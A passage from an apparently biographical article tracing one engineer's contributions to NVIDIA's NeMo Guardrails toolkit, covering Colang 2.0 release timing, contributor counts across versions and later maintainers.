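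According to the announcement, Colang 2.0 was expected to leave beta and become the default in version 0.11.0. By March 2025 the project's introductory page listed 0.12.0 instead, and the change still hasn't happened. The announcement was more accurate about the new version's main limitation, which was that developers couldn't yet use the library of built-in rails from Colang 2.0. It included a promise to address this over the next two major releases, and Dinu did much of the work in the first.

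### Dinu's position in 2025 and 2026

Dinu's eight changes in version 0.10.0 are the latest clear evidence of his work on the toolkit. That release probably dates from the second half of 2024, since it came after May 2024 and several versions before 0.12.0, which was current in March 2025. It is unclear what Dinu's job was in 2025 or 2026, or whether he was still at NVIDIA.

His absence from the next few releases is weak evidence that he left NVIDIA. Two of the changes in version 0.11.0 have no contributor listed, and Safety CLI's copy of the notes for 0.12.0 lists no contributors. Someone who stops contributing to one public repository may also have moved to internal software, another NVIDIA project or management. Dinu's publications don't show whether he left either. His author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, lists only the 2023 paper by Rebedea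 and colleagues, but many engineers at large companies rarely publish.

Other people have taken over much of the visible maintenance. Pouyanpi, whose first accepted pull request came in version 0.8.0, wrote more than half of the credited changes in both 0.10.0 and 0.11.0. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / NVIDIA issue stats* ranks the same account tenth among active maintainers across all NVIDIA repositories. According to GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*, the account tgasser-nv published version 0.22.0 on 22 May 2026. That release made the toolkit less dependent on LangChain, as many customers had asked, and added anonymous usage reporting that developers can turn off.
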